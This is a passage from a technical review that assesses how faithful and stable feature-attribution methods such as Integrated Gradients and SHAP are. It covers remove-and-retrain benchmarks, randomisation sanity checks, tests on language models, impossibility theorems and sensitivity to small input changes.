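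They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top. In an ordinary deletion test, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. When the model was retrained after each deletion, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

### Retraining after removal

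Hooker and colleagues turned this into a benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each attribution method, they scored the pixels in every training and test image, then replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset, and the full study needed 540 such datasets. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the method is at finding informative pixels.

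Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop all did worse than choosing pixels at random, on all three photograph collections and at every share of pixels removed. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU. None of the three methods beat a simple edge filter, which uses no information about the network. In an ordinary deletion test, all three had appeared to work.

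Later tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, gave similar results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy after retraining did not fall until 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly, even though it satisfies completeness and sensitivity. These axioms limit how a method divides up the output, but they do not guarantee that the top-scoring pixels are the ones a classifier needs.

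The bad result for Integrated Gradients depends partly on how the tester ranks the scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, so that a large negative score counted as much as a large positive one, all three methods moved from below random to slightly above it. Averaging the squared scores over 15 noisy copies of the image did far better than random, as did taking the variance of the scores over such copies. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, was still worse than random.

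ROAR avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, but it tests a different network from the one that produced the attributions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. But if accuracy doesn't drop, the original network may still have relied on those pixels. For example, Liu and Avci's toxicity filter reacted to the word "gay". If an engineer deleted that word from all comments and retrained the filter, the new filter could rely on insults instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then count the attribution to "gay" as wrong, although it correctly described the original filter. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where an attribution is often meant to expose a cue that the model did not need.

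ROAR scores also depend on the texture of a heatmap. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed heatmaps without using the model or the data. This cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They attribute the improvement to a bias towards blurry heatmaps, which they found on three image datasets. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports that smoothing its own method's heatmaps brought their ROAR results level with those of the best methods. The bias probably arises because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. When pixels are removed according to a speckled heatmap, a new network can fill the gaps from the pixels left nearby, which it cannot do when a blurry heatmap leads to a whole patch being removed. Hooker and colleagues had already noticed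 that their two best methods removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

The choice of features can also reveal the answer, a problem researchers call encoding. For example, a method could highlight the first word of a film review when the model's verdict is positive and the last word when it is negative. A new model trained only on the highlighted words and their positions would then predict the verdict perfectly, even if the words were "the" and "it", and a test based on that model's accuracy would rate the explanation as excellent. In ROAR, encoding can make a good method score badly. If the removed pixels form the outline of a bird, the retrained network may still recognise the bird from the shape of the gap.

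### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the input fixed and replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights were left. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original. If a method produces the same heatmap for a trained network and a random one, it cannot help anyone debug the trained one.

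Heatmaps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM barely changed, so both methods failed. Guided GradCAM multiplies Guided Backprop's scores by a coarser heatmap from a method called GradCAM. Heatmaps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM alone did change, so those methods passed. Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed to edge detectors, which produce attractive outlines of an object without using any network.

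Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result when a network's layers were randomised from the top down. In a heatmap for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, remained similar. But when the ranking took account of sign, it lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The shape can stay visible because every score is multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, the background scores 0 even in a random network, so the heatmap takes the shape of the digit.

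In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. Its Integrated Gradients heatmaps differed from those of a properly trained network, mainly in their signs, but still showed the digit clearly. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation. Someone reviewing a monitor's alarms would be especially likely to make this mistake if the software displayed only absolute values, because the signs would be lost.

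Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that similar heatmaps for a trained and a random network do not prove that a method ignores the network. In the standard dataset of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, so the same heatmap could be correct for both networks. The images used in the check are therefore a confounder, because they could make the heatmaps similar by themselves.

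One study tested attribution methods on tasks in which a trained network has to use a different part of the image than a random network would, so a faithful method should produce different heatmaps for the two. In one task, each image joined two small photographs, for example of an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. The trained network labeled about 77% of the images correctly. Its Guided Backprop heatmap highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's heatmap covered both photographs. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed the check on these tasks.

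Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method that ignores the model shouldn't be used to debug it. They doubt that the check can do much more than exclude such methods, since both methods they tried pass it on suitable tasks. However, their evidence consists of example heatmaps, and Adebayo and colleagues mainly warned against judging heatmaps by eye.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also disputes using these checks to evaluate explanations. A method that returned new random noise for every network would pass easily, because its heatmaps would always change. The checks also scramble the network from the top down, so the lower layers stay intact for most of the test and keep responding strongly to the same parts of the image. Even a faithful heatmap should therefore still somewhat resemble the original, which makes the amount of change a poor basis for ranking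 methods.

### Planting a known feature

Another approach is to control what the model learns. Zhou, Booth and colleagues propose modifying a dataset so that the right attribution is known (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021). For example, an engineer could shuffle the labels of photographs between two classes, then stamp a small mark on every photograph that now has one of the two labels. Nothing else in the photographs predicts the shuffled labels, so a network that labels new photographs correctly far more than half the time must be using the mark.

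Zhou and colleagues used this kind of ground truth to evaluate saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (extracts that a model selects as the basis for its answer). They found several deficiencies and recommend that developers test any new method this way before deploying it. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained models whose features had known relative importance and found that some methods are more likely than others to give high scores to features that matter little. Such errors can lead someone investigating an alarm to spend time on the wrong part of the input.

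Attributions do well on some planted tests. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks also have known answers, and in their examples both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object.

Tests with planted features come closest to measuring faithfulness, but only for the features someone thought to plant. A method that finds a small, sharp stamp in one place may still miss a cue spread over the whole image, such as a slight tint from one hospital's scanner. Even for a stamp, the right answer can be unclear. If photographs without the stamp belong to the other class, the network identifies that class by the stamp's absence, and it is hard to say which pixels a correct heatmap should highlight.

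### Tests on language models

Recent tests on language models mostly refine the deletion test. In one common version, the tester blanks out words at random, keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, and measures how much the model's predictions change. This uses the whole range of scores without needing a cut-off between important and unimportant words.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this version favours methods that give words high scores in general. A method that gives two words scores of 0.8 and 0.4 ranks them the same way as one that gives them 0.4 and 0.2, but the first keeps twice as many words on average, so it preserves more of the model's output. On a set of film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, beating every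 established method in the comparison. Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 keep half the words on average, and squaring them reduces this to 41%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under the curve. They use five datasets and two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral.

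With the correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on both models, but no method was clearly best. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.504 against 0.427 for random scores on one model, and 0.458 against 0.365 on the other. The results for comprehensiveness were weaker. Integrated Gradients beat random scores on one model, with 0.864 against 0.779, and tied with them at 0.499 on the other. Most methods did better than random only when the target share was above about half. Huang and Chan cannot say whether this is because the models need context or because the methods put the top few words in the wrong order. The difference matters to people reviewing alarms because they will usually look at only the top few words.

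Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness score on both models. On one model, its lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores were several times larger than on the other four datasets. Its average over those four was the fourth best of the nine methods.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, give Integrated Gradients a better result. They blanked out the top-scoring words, then separately blanked out everything else, and measured the probability of the correct next word each time. The total score is the probability that survives in the second case minus the probability that survives in the first, summarised over different numbers of words. On Llama-3.1-8B it came to:

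| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Integrated Gradients was clearly better than random on all three tasks, but average attention was better still and takes far less computation. The size of the advantage depended heavily on the task. When the answer is in one part of a passage, a few words decide the output, and blanking them destroys it. A film review repeats its verdict in many places, so the model kept most of its confidence in the right answer even after the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest were blanked. As is common in this literature, the best-performing method was the one that Jantsch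 and colleagues were proposing.

Long answers are also harder to attribute, because a language model's last sentence depends on the sentences it has already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that most methods ignore this. Suppose a model reads facts A and B, writes an intermediate step, and then writes its answer. An attribution method gives A 0.2 of the credit for the answer and the intermediate step 0.8, and it splits the credit for the intermediate step equally between A and B. The usual procedure counts only direct links from the prompt to the answer, so A gets 0.2 and B gets nothing. Walker and Ewetz's system, CAGE, also counts the links through the intermediate step, so A gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and B gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

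Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five existing attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, on four language models. It improved on the usual procedure in all 80 deletion comparisons in the main results, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a third. CAGE sets all negative scores to zero to keep the graph stable, so a sentence that made the answer less likely does not appear in the explanation. They describe the graph as a structured abstraction and do not claim that it reproduces the model's internal computation.

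Another test inserted the sentence "Unrelated sentence." at several points in arithmetic word problems and checked whether the attributions covered the original sentences. An original sentence counts as covered if its share of the total score is between half and one and a half times an equal share among the original sentences. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. But with three original and three inserted sentences, a method that gave all six the same score would get full marks, because each original sentence would have a sixth of the total, exactly half of an equal share of a third. The best method tested averaged 0.635 out of 1. The test also assumes that the model relies about equally on every original sentence, which nobody has checked.

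### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement means that the attribution scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how much a given alteration to the input, such as masking a word, changes the output. Validity means that the model's training covered inputs altered in that way, so its response to them is not an extrapolation. On this definition, an attribution is faithful only for a particular model, set of alterations and tolerance.

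Integrated Gradients gives the product x₁ × x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 identical scores at (1, 1), with ½ for each feature. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the average by ½, which matches the score, but lowers the product by 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the attribution is therefore faithful for the average and unfaithful for the product. Setting both features to 0 lowers both outputs by 1, which matches the sum of the scores. Completeness guarantees agreement only for this intervention, which resets every feature to the baseline.

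Madsen and colleagues count Integrated Gradients among gradient methods, which they argue cannot guarantee agreement because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know what happens when a word is missing. Methods that replace words and measure how the output changes, such as SHAP, cannot guarantee validity because the replacements are usually unlike the training data. An ordinary deletion test has the same defect. Huang and Chan blank words by setting the numbers that represent them to zero, and concede that the result may differ from natural text.

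As a remedy, Madsen and colleagues propose masking words throughout training, so that the model learns what a missing word means. They built an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, this way. They define a word's attribution as the change in output when a mask replaces it, so the attribution of a single word matches the effect of masking it by definition. This agreement does not extend to masking several words at once. In a comment with two insults, masking either one may leave the output unchanged even though masking both changes it greatly.

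The paper comes from Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, so its criticism of other methods also promotes the company's own product. Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 work on scrambled networks, is a co-author. The definition is useful regardless of the model's merits. A team that trained a safety detector with masked inputs from the start could run a valid deletion test on the same network it later deployed, which is not possible with ROAR. The team would have to retrain a detector already in service, and the results would then apply to the retrained version.

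### Whether the rankings agree

Different tests often rank the same methods differently. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM do very well on other measures but fail the randomisation check. Walker and Ewetz's results allow a more direct comparison, because they ran two tests on the same arithmetic problems and models. With the usual procedure on Qwen 3 8B, the five methods scored as follows:

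| Method | Coverage of original sentences (higher is better) | Rank | Output left after deletion (lower is better) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.582 | 1 | 0.204 | 4 |
| Context length probing | 0.423 | 2 | 0.161 | 1 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.406 | 3 | 0.223 | 5 |
| ReAGent | 0.250 | 4 | 0.202 | 3 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.230 | 5 | 0.195 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first on coverage but fourth on deletion, while sentence replacement ranked last on coverage but second on deletion. Both methods showed the same reversal on the smaller Qwen model. Part of the reason may be that the deletion test is almost the same as sentence replacement, which swaps a sentence for end-of-text markers and measures the drop in the output's probability. This gives sentence replacement an advantage on that test. But on Llama 3 8B, the two tests ranked the methods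 in the same order, except for a tie for last place on deletion. Integrated Gradients was part of that tie, and its coverage was 0.160, compared with 0.551 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

Similar tests can also disagree. In Huang and Chan's tests, the corrected scores for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients differed by less than 0.015 on average, for both models and both properties. In Jantsch and colleagues' tests on one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, the plain gradient was no better than random for questions about a passage, and Integrated Gradients scored more than 60 points higher. Both groups blanked words by setting the numbers that represent them to zero, but Huang and Chan did so at random in proportion to the scores, while Jantsch and colleagues either removed the top-ranked words or kept only those words. A good result for Integrated Gradients in one published test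 is therefore weak evidence about how well it would work on a different detector, or on the same detector when the input is changed in a different way.

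## What has been proved about the limits of attribution?

Tests on particular models don't show whether a different attribution method would do better. Theorems can answer part of that question, because they cover whole families of methods and assume that the software computes the scores exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) proves that any method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. The result requires the model to come from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

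### Two functions with the same score

Suppose a model has a single feature t, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One possible model is f(t) = t. Another, g, rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 2 at t = ½, then falls linearly through 1 at t = 1.

| t | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(t) | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Integrated Gradients gives t a score of 1 in both models. The gradient of f is 1 along the whole line, while the gradient of g is 4 on the first half and −2 on the second, which also averages to 1. Any complete method, including SHAP, must give the same score, because with only one feature it has to attribute the whole change in the output to that feature. Yet raising t slightly from 1 increases f and decreases g.

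If t is the temperature of a reactor and the model is a fault detector, an operator who sees an attribution of +1 for temperature might cool the reactor to lower the alarm score. That works if the detector is f, but if it is g, cooling raises the alarm score until the temperature is halfway back to the baseline. The attribution is correct in both cases, but it measures how much the output rose between the baseline and the input, and the operator needs to know how the output changes near the input.

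A score of 0 can mislead in the same way. If a function rises to 1 at t = ½ and returns to 0 at t = 1, t gets a score of 0, even though lowering t from 1 to 0.9 raises the output by 0.2. Liu and Avci penalized attributions to identity words, but their filter could in principle have satisfied that penalty with a response of this shape.

### From the example to a theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know whether a model has a certain property, for example that slightly raising one feature raises the output. The user applies a rule that answers yes or no based on the attribution, possibly with some randomness. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability that it answers yes across all models in the class that have the property. (This resembles recall and is unrelated to the sensitivity axiom.) Its specificity is the lowest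 probability that it answers no across all models in the class that lack the property.

A person who ignores the attribution and says yes 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Any other rate of guessing also gives a total of 1. According to the theorem, every rule based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

This follows from the two functions above, because only f has the property but both have the same attribution. Any rule that uses only the attribution therefore returns yes with the same probability p for both, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p.

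The general proof constructs a pair like this for any two behaviours near the input. It fixes each function's behaviour there, then changes the function somewhere between that neighbourhood and the baseline until the score has the required value. The same construction works with more features. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, Integrated Gradients and SHAP score each feature using only its own function, so the proof can change one function and keep the others fixed.

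This requires two assumptions. The baseline has to lie outside the neighbourhood, which leaves room for the bend, and the class has to contain the piecewise linear functions that the proof uses. Networks of ReLUs can represent such functions easily. For t ≥ 0, the function g is a network with two ReLU neurons:

g(t) = 4 × ReLU(t) − 6 × ReLU(t − ½)

Besides the direction of a small change, the theorem also applies to recourse and to finding spurious features. In recourse, a person who received an unwanted decision asks which change to their features would reverse it. In finding spurious features, the user asks whether the output depends on a feature at all near the input. A function that rises to 1 at t = ½ and then stays flat has the same score as f, although small changes to t at the input don't change its output.

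### Do trained networks behave like the constructions?

The theorem shows that each rule fails for some model in the class. A deployed detector was not chosen to defeat the rule, so the rule might still work for it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on tabular and image datasets, and found that Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than random guessing at questions of this kind. These results suggest that the failures are not limited to contrived functions, but they do not give an error rate for any other detector.

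The problem arises even with a function as ordinary as the parabola 4t(1 − t), which is low at both ends and high in the middle. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 0.75, the score is +0.75, but the slope at the input is −2. A detector of chemical faults could respond like this to any variable that is most dangerous in the middle of its range.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) shows the effect by plotting attributions for functions of two features over the whole plane. In one function, the interesting structure is close to the origin, but it causes long streaks in the attributions of points far away. This happens because complete methods have to account for the whole change in output from the baseline, including changes caused by structure along the way. The streaks differ by method, since Integrated Gradients follows a single line and SHAP moves parallel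 to the axes. The paper presents these plots as diagnostics rather than benchmarks, and they cannot show how often a large network has such structure.

Some evidence suggests that trained models can make equivalent predictions but have different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares such models. When two models of the same type were trained on the same split of the data, their attributions ranked the features identically, with a correlation of 1.000. Between different types of model, such as trees and linear models, the paper reports a disagreement rate of 61.9%, which it calls the lottery rate. Neural networks also disagreed with one another, at a rate of 34.4%, which the paper acknowledges its theorem does not explain.

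These disagreements are the reverse of the case in the impossibility theorem, where one attribution fits two behaviours. They don't prove that any attribution was wrong, because models that agree on the data may differ elsewhere. That possibility is relevant to the theorem because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a route from a black image or an empty text to a real input. The data fix the model's outputs where there are examples but leave it free on much of that route.

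### Restricting the model or the neighbourhood

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere and dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives its coefficient. Engineers can also impose a weaker restriction by building a detector whose output never falls as the temperature rises. This rules out g and guarantees that cooling won't raise the alarm score, although cooling may leave the score unchanged if the output has saturated.

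Limiting how steep the model can be works only if the limit is tight. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and a score of 1:

- If the slope can be at most 4 in either direction, the function can climb to 2.5 on the way and fall back by 1.5.
- With a limit of 1.5, it can climb to 1.25 and fall back by 0.25.
- With a limit of 1, it has to rise steadily all the way, as f does.

Even with the last limit, the function could start decreasing immediately beyond the input. Ruling that out requires a limit on how fast the slope can change.

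Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different criterion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start from the set of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows about it. Seeing the model's output for one input narrows this set, and the explanation may narrow it further. They call an explanation informative if it lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. An explanation that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful by many definitions, but it is uninformative because it rules out no further functions.

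| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function with bounded outputs | a function whose gradient is limited and cannot change too fast |
| Gradient with a guarantee that it varies slowly nearby | – | a differentiable function with a limited gradient |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |

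A decision tree computes its output by testing feature values in sequence. The SHAP scores for an input depend on the tree's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can produce the required average and the required outputs at those points using only tiny regions. Its outputs elsewhere can be anything, so the scores barely constrain it. A tree of limited depth has too few regions for this.

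Günther and colleagues did not analyse Integrated Gradients, but the negative result for plain gradients probably carries over to it. They suggest that it might behave differently because the line it integrates along crosses more of the input space. That difference may not help much, because in a model with two or more features, one could alter a differentiable function inside a very narrow tube around the line. This would change the scores but leave nearly all other outputs the same.

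Günther and colleagues' positive results require information that the scores do not contain. A developer would have to disclose, and ideally prove, that the model is simple or that the explanation stays nearly the same throughout a stated neighbourhood. They consider current explanations of single decisions meaningless for auditing and regulation without such an assertion. This is a strong reading of their own definition. An explanation can fail to shrink the set of all differentiable functions and still be useful for the much smaller set that training produces, but nobody has a good mathematical description of that smaller set.

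Smoothness is not a general remedy either. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) argues that SHAP scores can mislead even for models with bounded slopes and for infinitely differentiable models.

The theorem still applies to a smaller neighbourhood, which leaves more room for the bend. It no longer applies if the neighbourhood is large enough to include the baseline, but the question then becomes how the output would change if the feature returned to its baseline value. For a model with one feature, the score gives that change exactly. With several features, completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the change when all the features return together. An operator could still use this by choosing the plant's normal state as the baseline. The attribution scores would then add up to the amount by which the alarm score would fall if every variable returned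 to normal.

### Methods outside the theorem

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. At t = 1 it is 1 for f and −2 for g, so its sign gives the right direction in both cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient solves some local tasks of this kind that methods that are both complete and linear cannot.

The gradient has the opposite weakness, however. The function t + 0.001 × sin(10,000t) stays within 0.001 of a straight line, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. At many points the gradient is therefore negative, even though any increase in t large enough to matter would raise the output. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, gives a score within 0.001 of the correct 1. Each method is reliable where the other fails, so choosing between them requires knowing the shape of the function, which is what the user wanted the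 attribution for. SmoothGrad averages away such ripples if its noise is much wider than they are, but if the noise is too wide, the result again mixes in the function's behaviour far from the input.

The theorem as stated also does not cover relevance propagation, because its scores depend on how the network is built and which rule is used. For the two-neuron version of g, a rule that ignores the constant −½ gives t a score of 1, as Integrated Gradients does. The epsilon rule, if it gives the constant a share, gives t a score of about −2. That score has the right sign for the operator's question, but no theorem guarantees that the epsilon rule will give the right sign in a larger network.

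A separate theorem shows that no attribution method, including the gradient, can always point to a change that would help and also vary smoothly with the input. Suppose an alarm stops when a valve is at most 40% open or at least 60% open, and an operator can move the valve by up to 10 percentage points. At 49% only closing the valve works, and at 51% only opening it does, so a useful score for the valve has to change sign somewhere between them. If the score changes smoothly, it passes through zero, where it doesn't indicate which way to move the valve even though a solution exists. If it jumps, two nearly identical situations get opposite explanations. A method that always points to a helpful change must therefore sometimes be unstable, and an unstable attribution is not necessarily faulty.

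*InstaSHAP* (2025) replies most directly to Bilodeau and colleagues, pointing out that their theorem concerns the scores for one input. Someone who has SHAP scores for many inputs can answer the same questions. For the two functions above, the score at t = 0.9 is 0.9 for f and 1.2 for g, while both score 1 at t = 1, so f is rising and g is falling. The reply is correct, but explaining an alarm then takes more than one attribution. In this example, computing the extra score is also hardly different from running the model at t = 0.9, since each score is the output minus a constant.

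*InstaSHAP* argues that SHAP's real limitation is how it handles interactions between features, which these theorems cannot reveal because they vary one feature at a time. This criticism would further weaken the case for attributions, because SHAP would have trouble with a detector that needs two suspicious phrases together, even if the detector's response to each phrase were simple.

### Correlated and suppressor features

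*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves a different limit, which concerns retraining. Suppose two sensors in a plant give almost the same readings. One training run may produce a detector that relies mainly on the first, and the next run an equally accurate detector that relies mainly on the second. If a ranking always puts the sensor the detector relies on first, it is faithful to each detector but changes between runs, so it is not stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the order of the two sensors open. The preprint calls a ranking complete if it leaves no order open. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to scores adding up to the output. The preprint concludes that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

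The proof takes four lines and assumes only that such equally good models exist. The preprint also includes a computer-checked version. For a safety team, the result means that a change in the top-ranked sensor after retraining may reflect a real change in the detector, even if its accuracy is the same. Averaging attributions over many retrained models gives a steadier ranking, but that ranking describes the group rather than the single model that raised the alarm.

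Attributions can also describe a model correctly but mislead people about the world, even when the model is linear. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the prediction target but help the model cancel out noise. Suppose one sensor records a fault signal plus the hum of a pump, and a second sensor records only the hum. The best detector subtracts the second reading from the first. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and relevance propagation all give the second sensor a non-zero score. This score is faithful because the detector uses that sensor, but an engineer who took it as evidence of a fault in the pump would be mistaken.

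### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their theorem that once users have specified exactly what they want to know, they can find out by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For example, to learn whether raising t from 1 to 1.1 raises the output, a user can run the model at both values. The output of f rises from 1 to 1.1, while the output of g falls from 1 to 0.8. This takes two runs, far fewer than Integrated Gradients needs, and requires no assumption about the baseline.

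The number of queries needed rises steeply when the question covers every combination of changes to several features. Suppose the behaviour the user is looking for occupies 40% of each feature's range. A random query finds it with probability 0.4 when there is one feature, and with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, when there are ten. Finding it with 90% probability then takes 5 queries for one feature, about 22,000 for ten, and over 200 million for 20.

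An image or a long conversation has far more than 20 features, so nobody can search all the combinations. Direct queries are still practical for narrow questions, such as whether a filter would still flag a comment with the word "gay" replaced by "straight", and for a plant with only a few variables that matter. But the user has to know what to ask. An attribution may help by suggesting which words or sensors to test first. The theorems do not rule out that use, because the conclusion then rests on a test of the model, not on the attribution.

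Outsiders may also need an impractically large number of queries to check a model's explanations when the model has many input features. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of users, who can see a model's decisions and the provider's explanations for them. Because the provider could have made the explanations up, the auditor pools the decisions and explanations and looks for contradictions. Each explanation applies only to a small region around one input, so the auditor can find a contradiction only by having several inputs in the same region. With many features, random inputs almost never fall that close together.

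## How much do attributions change when the input, the baseline or the method changes?

Suppose a plant has two temperature sensors, and a detector's alarm score is the higher of the two readings, max(x₁, x₂). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the readings (1.00, 1.01) attributions of 0 and 1.01. If the readings change to (1.01, 1.00), the attributions become 1.01 and 0. Each reading has changed by only about 1% and the alarm score is still 1.01, but all of the attribution has moved from the second sensor to the first.

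On the line from the baseline to the first input, x₂ is larger than x₁ at every point after the start, so only x₂ has a non-zero gradient. On the line to the second input, only x₁ has a non-zero gradient. The two lines run close together on opposite sides of the kink at x₁ = x₂, where the gradient jumps.

### Kinks, curvature and smoothing

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. In a smooth model, the gradient changes gradually, at a rate that depends on the curvature. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, approximate the change in the gradient as the model's second derivatives multiplied by the change in the input. They also blame the number of features, since tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large effect.

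Ordinary training does little to prevent this. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026), standard training objectives do not control the gradient with respect to the input, and this gradient looks more like random noise as networks get deeper. Integrated Gradients averages out some of the noise along its line, but averaging does not help when the whole line runs beside a kink, as in the sensor example.

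*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) derives a bound on how far the gradient can turn while the output stays the same. A hiker who follows a contour line stays at the same height, and the steepest way up is always at right angles to the path. Where the path bends sharply, the steepest direction turns with it. For the two sensors, the contour for an output of 1.01 is a right-angled corner, with one input on each side of it.

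The bound applies to a network whose ReLUs have been replaced by softplus, a rounded version with the formula ln(1 + e^(βz))/β. A larger β makes the corner sharper. As long as the gradient does not get too close to zero,

change in the gradient's direction ≤ λ × d ≤ β × C × d

Here λ is the largest curvature of the contour, d is the length of the shortest path along the contour between the two inputs, and C depends on the network's weights. That path can be much longer than the straight line between the inputs, so two images that look the same can have very different gradients.

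Lowering β lowers the bound. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore propose computing the attribution on a smoothed copy of the network. The sensor example shows the effect, because max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and softplus can replace the ReLU. At (1.00, 1.01), Integrated Gradients then gives:

| Smoothing | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Output of the smoothed function |
|---|---|---|---|
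| None | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| β = 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| β = 100 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| β = 10 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.70 |

Lowering β reduces the effect of the two scores swapping places at (1.01, 1.00), but the attribution then explains the smoothed function instead of the detector. At β = 1, the smoothed function outputs 1.70, while the detector outputs 1.01. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of around 1 works well for image networks.

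SmoothGrad has a similar effect. For a network with one layer, averaging gradients over enough noisy copies of the input, with a suitable distribution of noise, provably equals smoothing with softplus. In deeper networks the heatmaps only look alike. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses random noise, but to certify the stability of individual pixels' attributions.

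### Changes to the input

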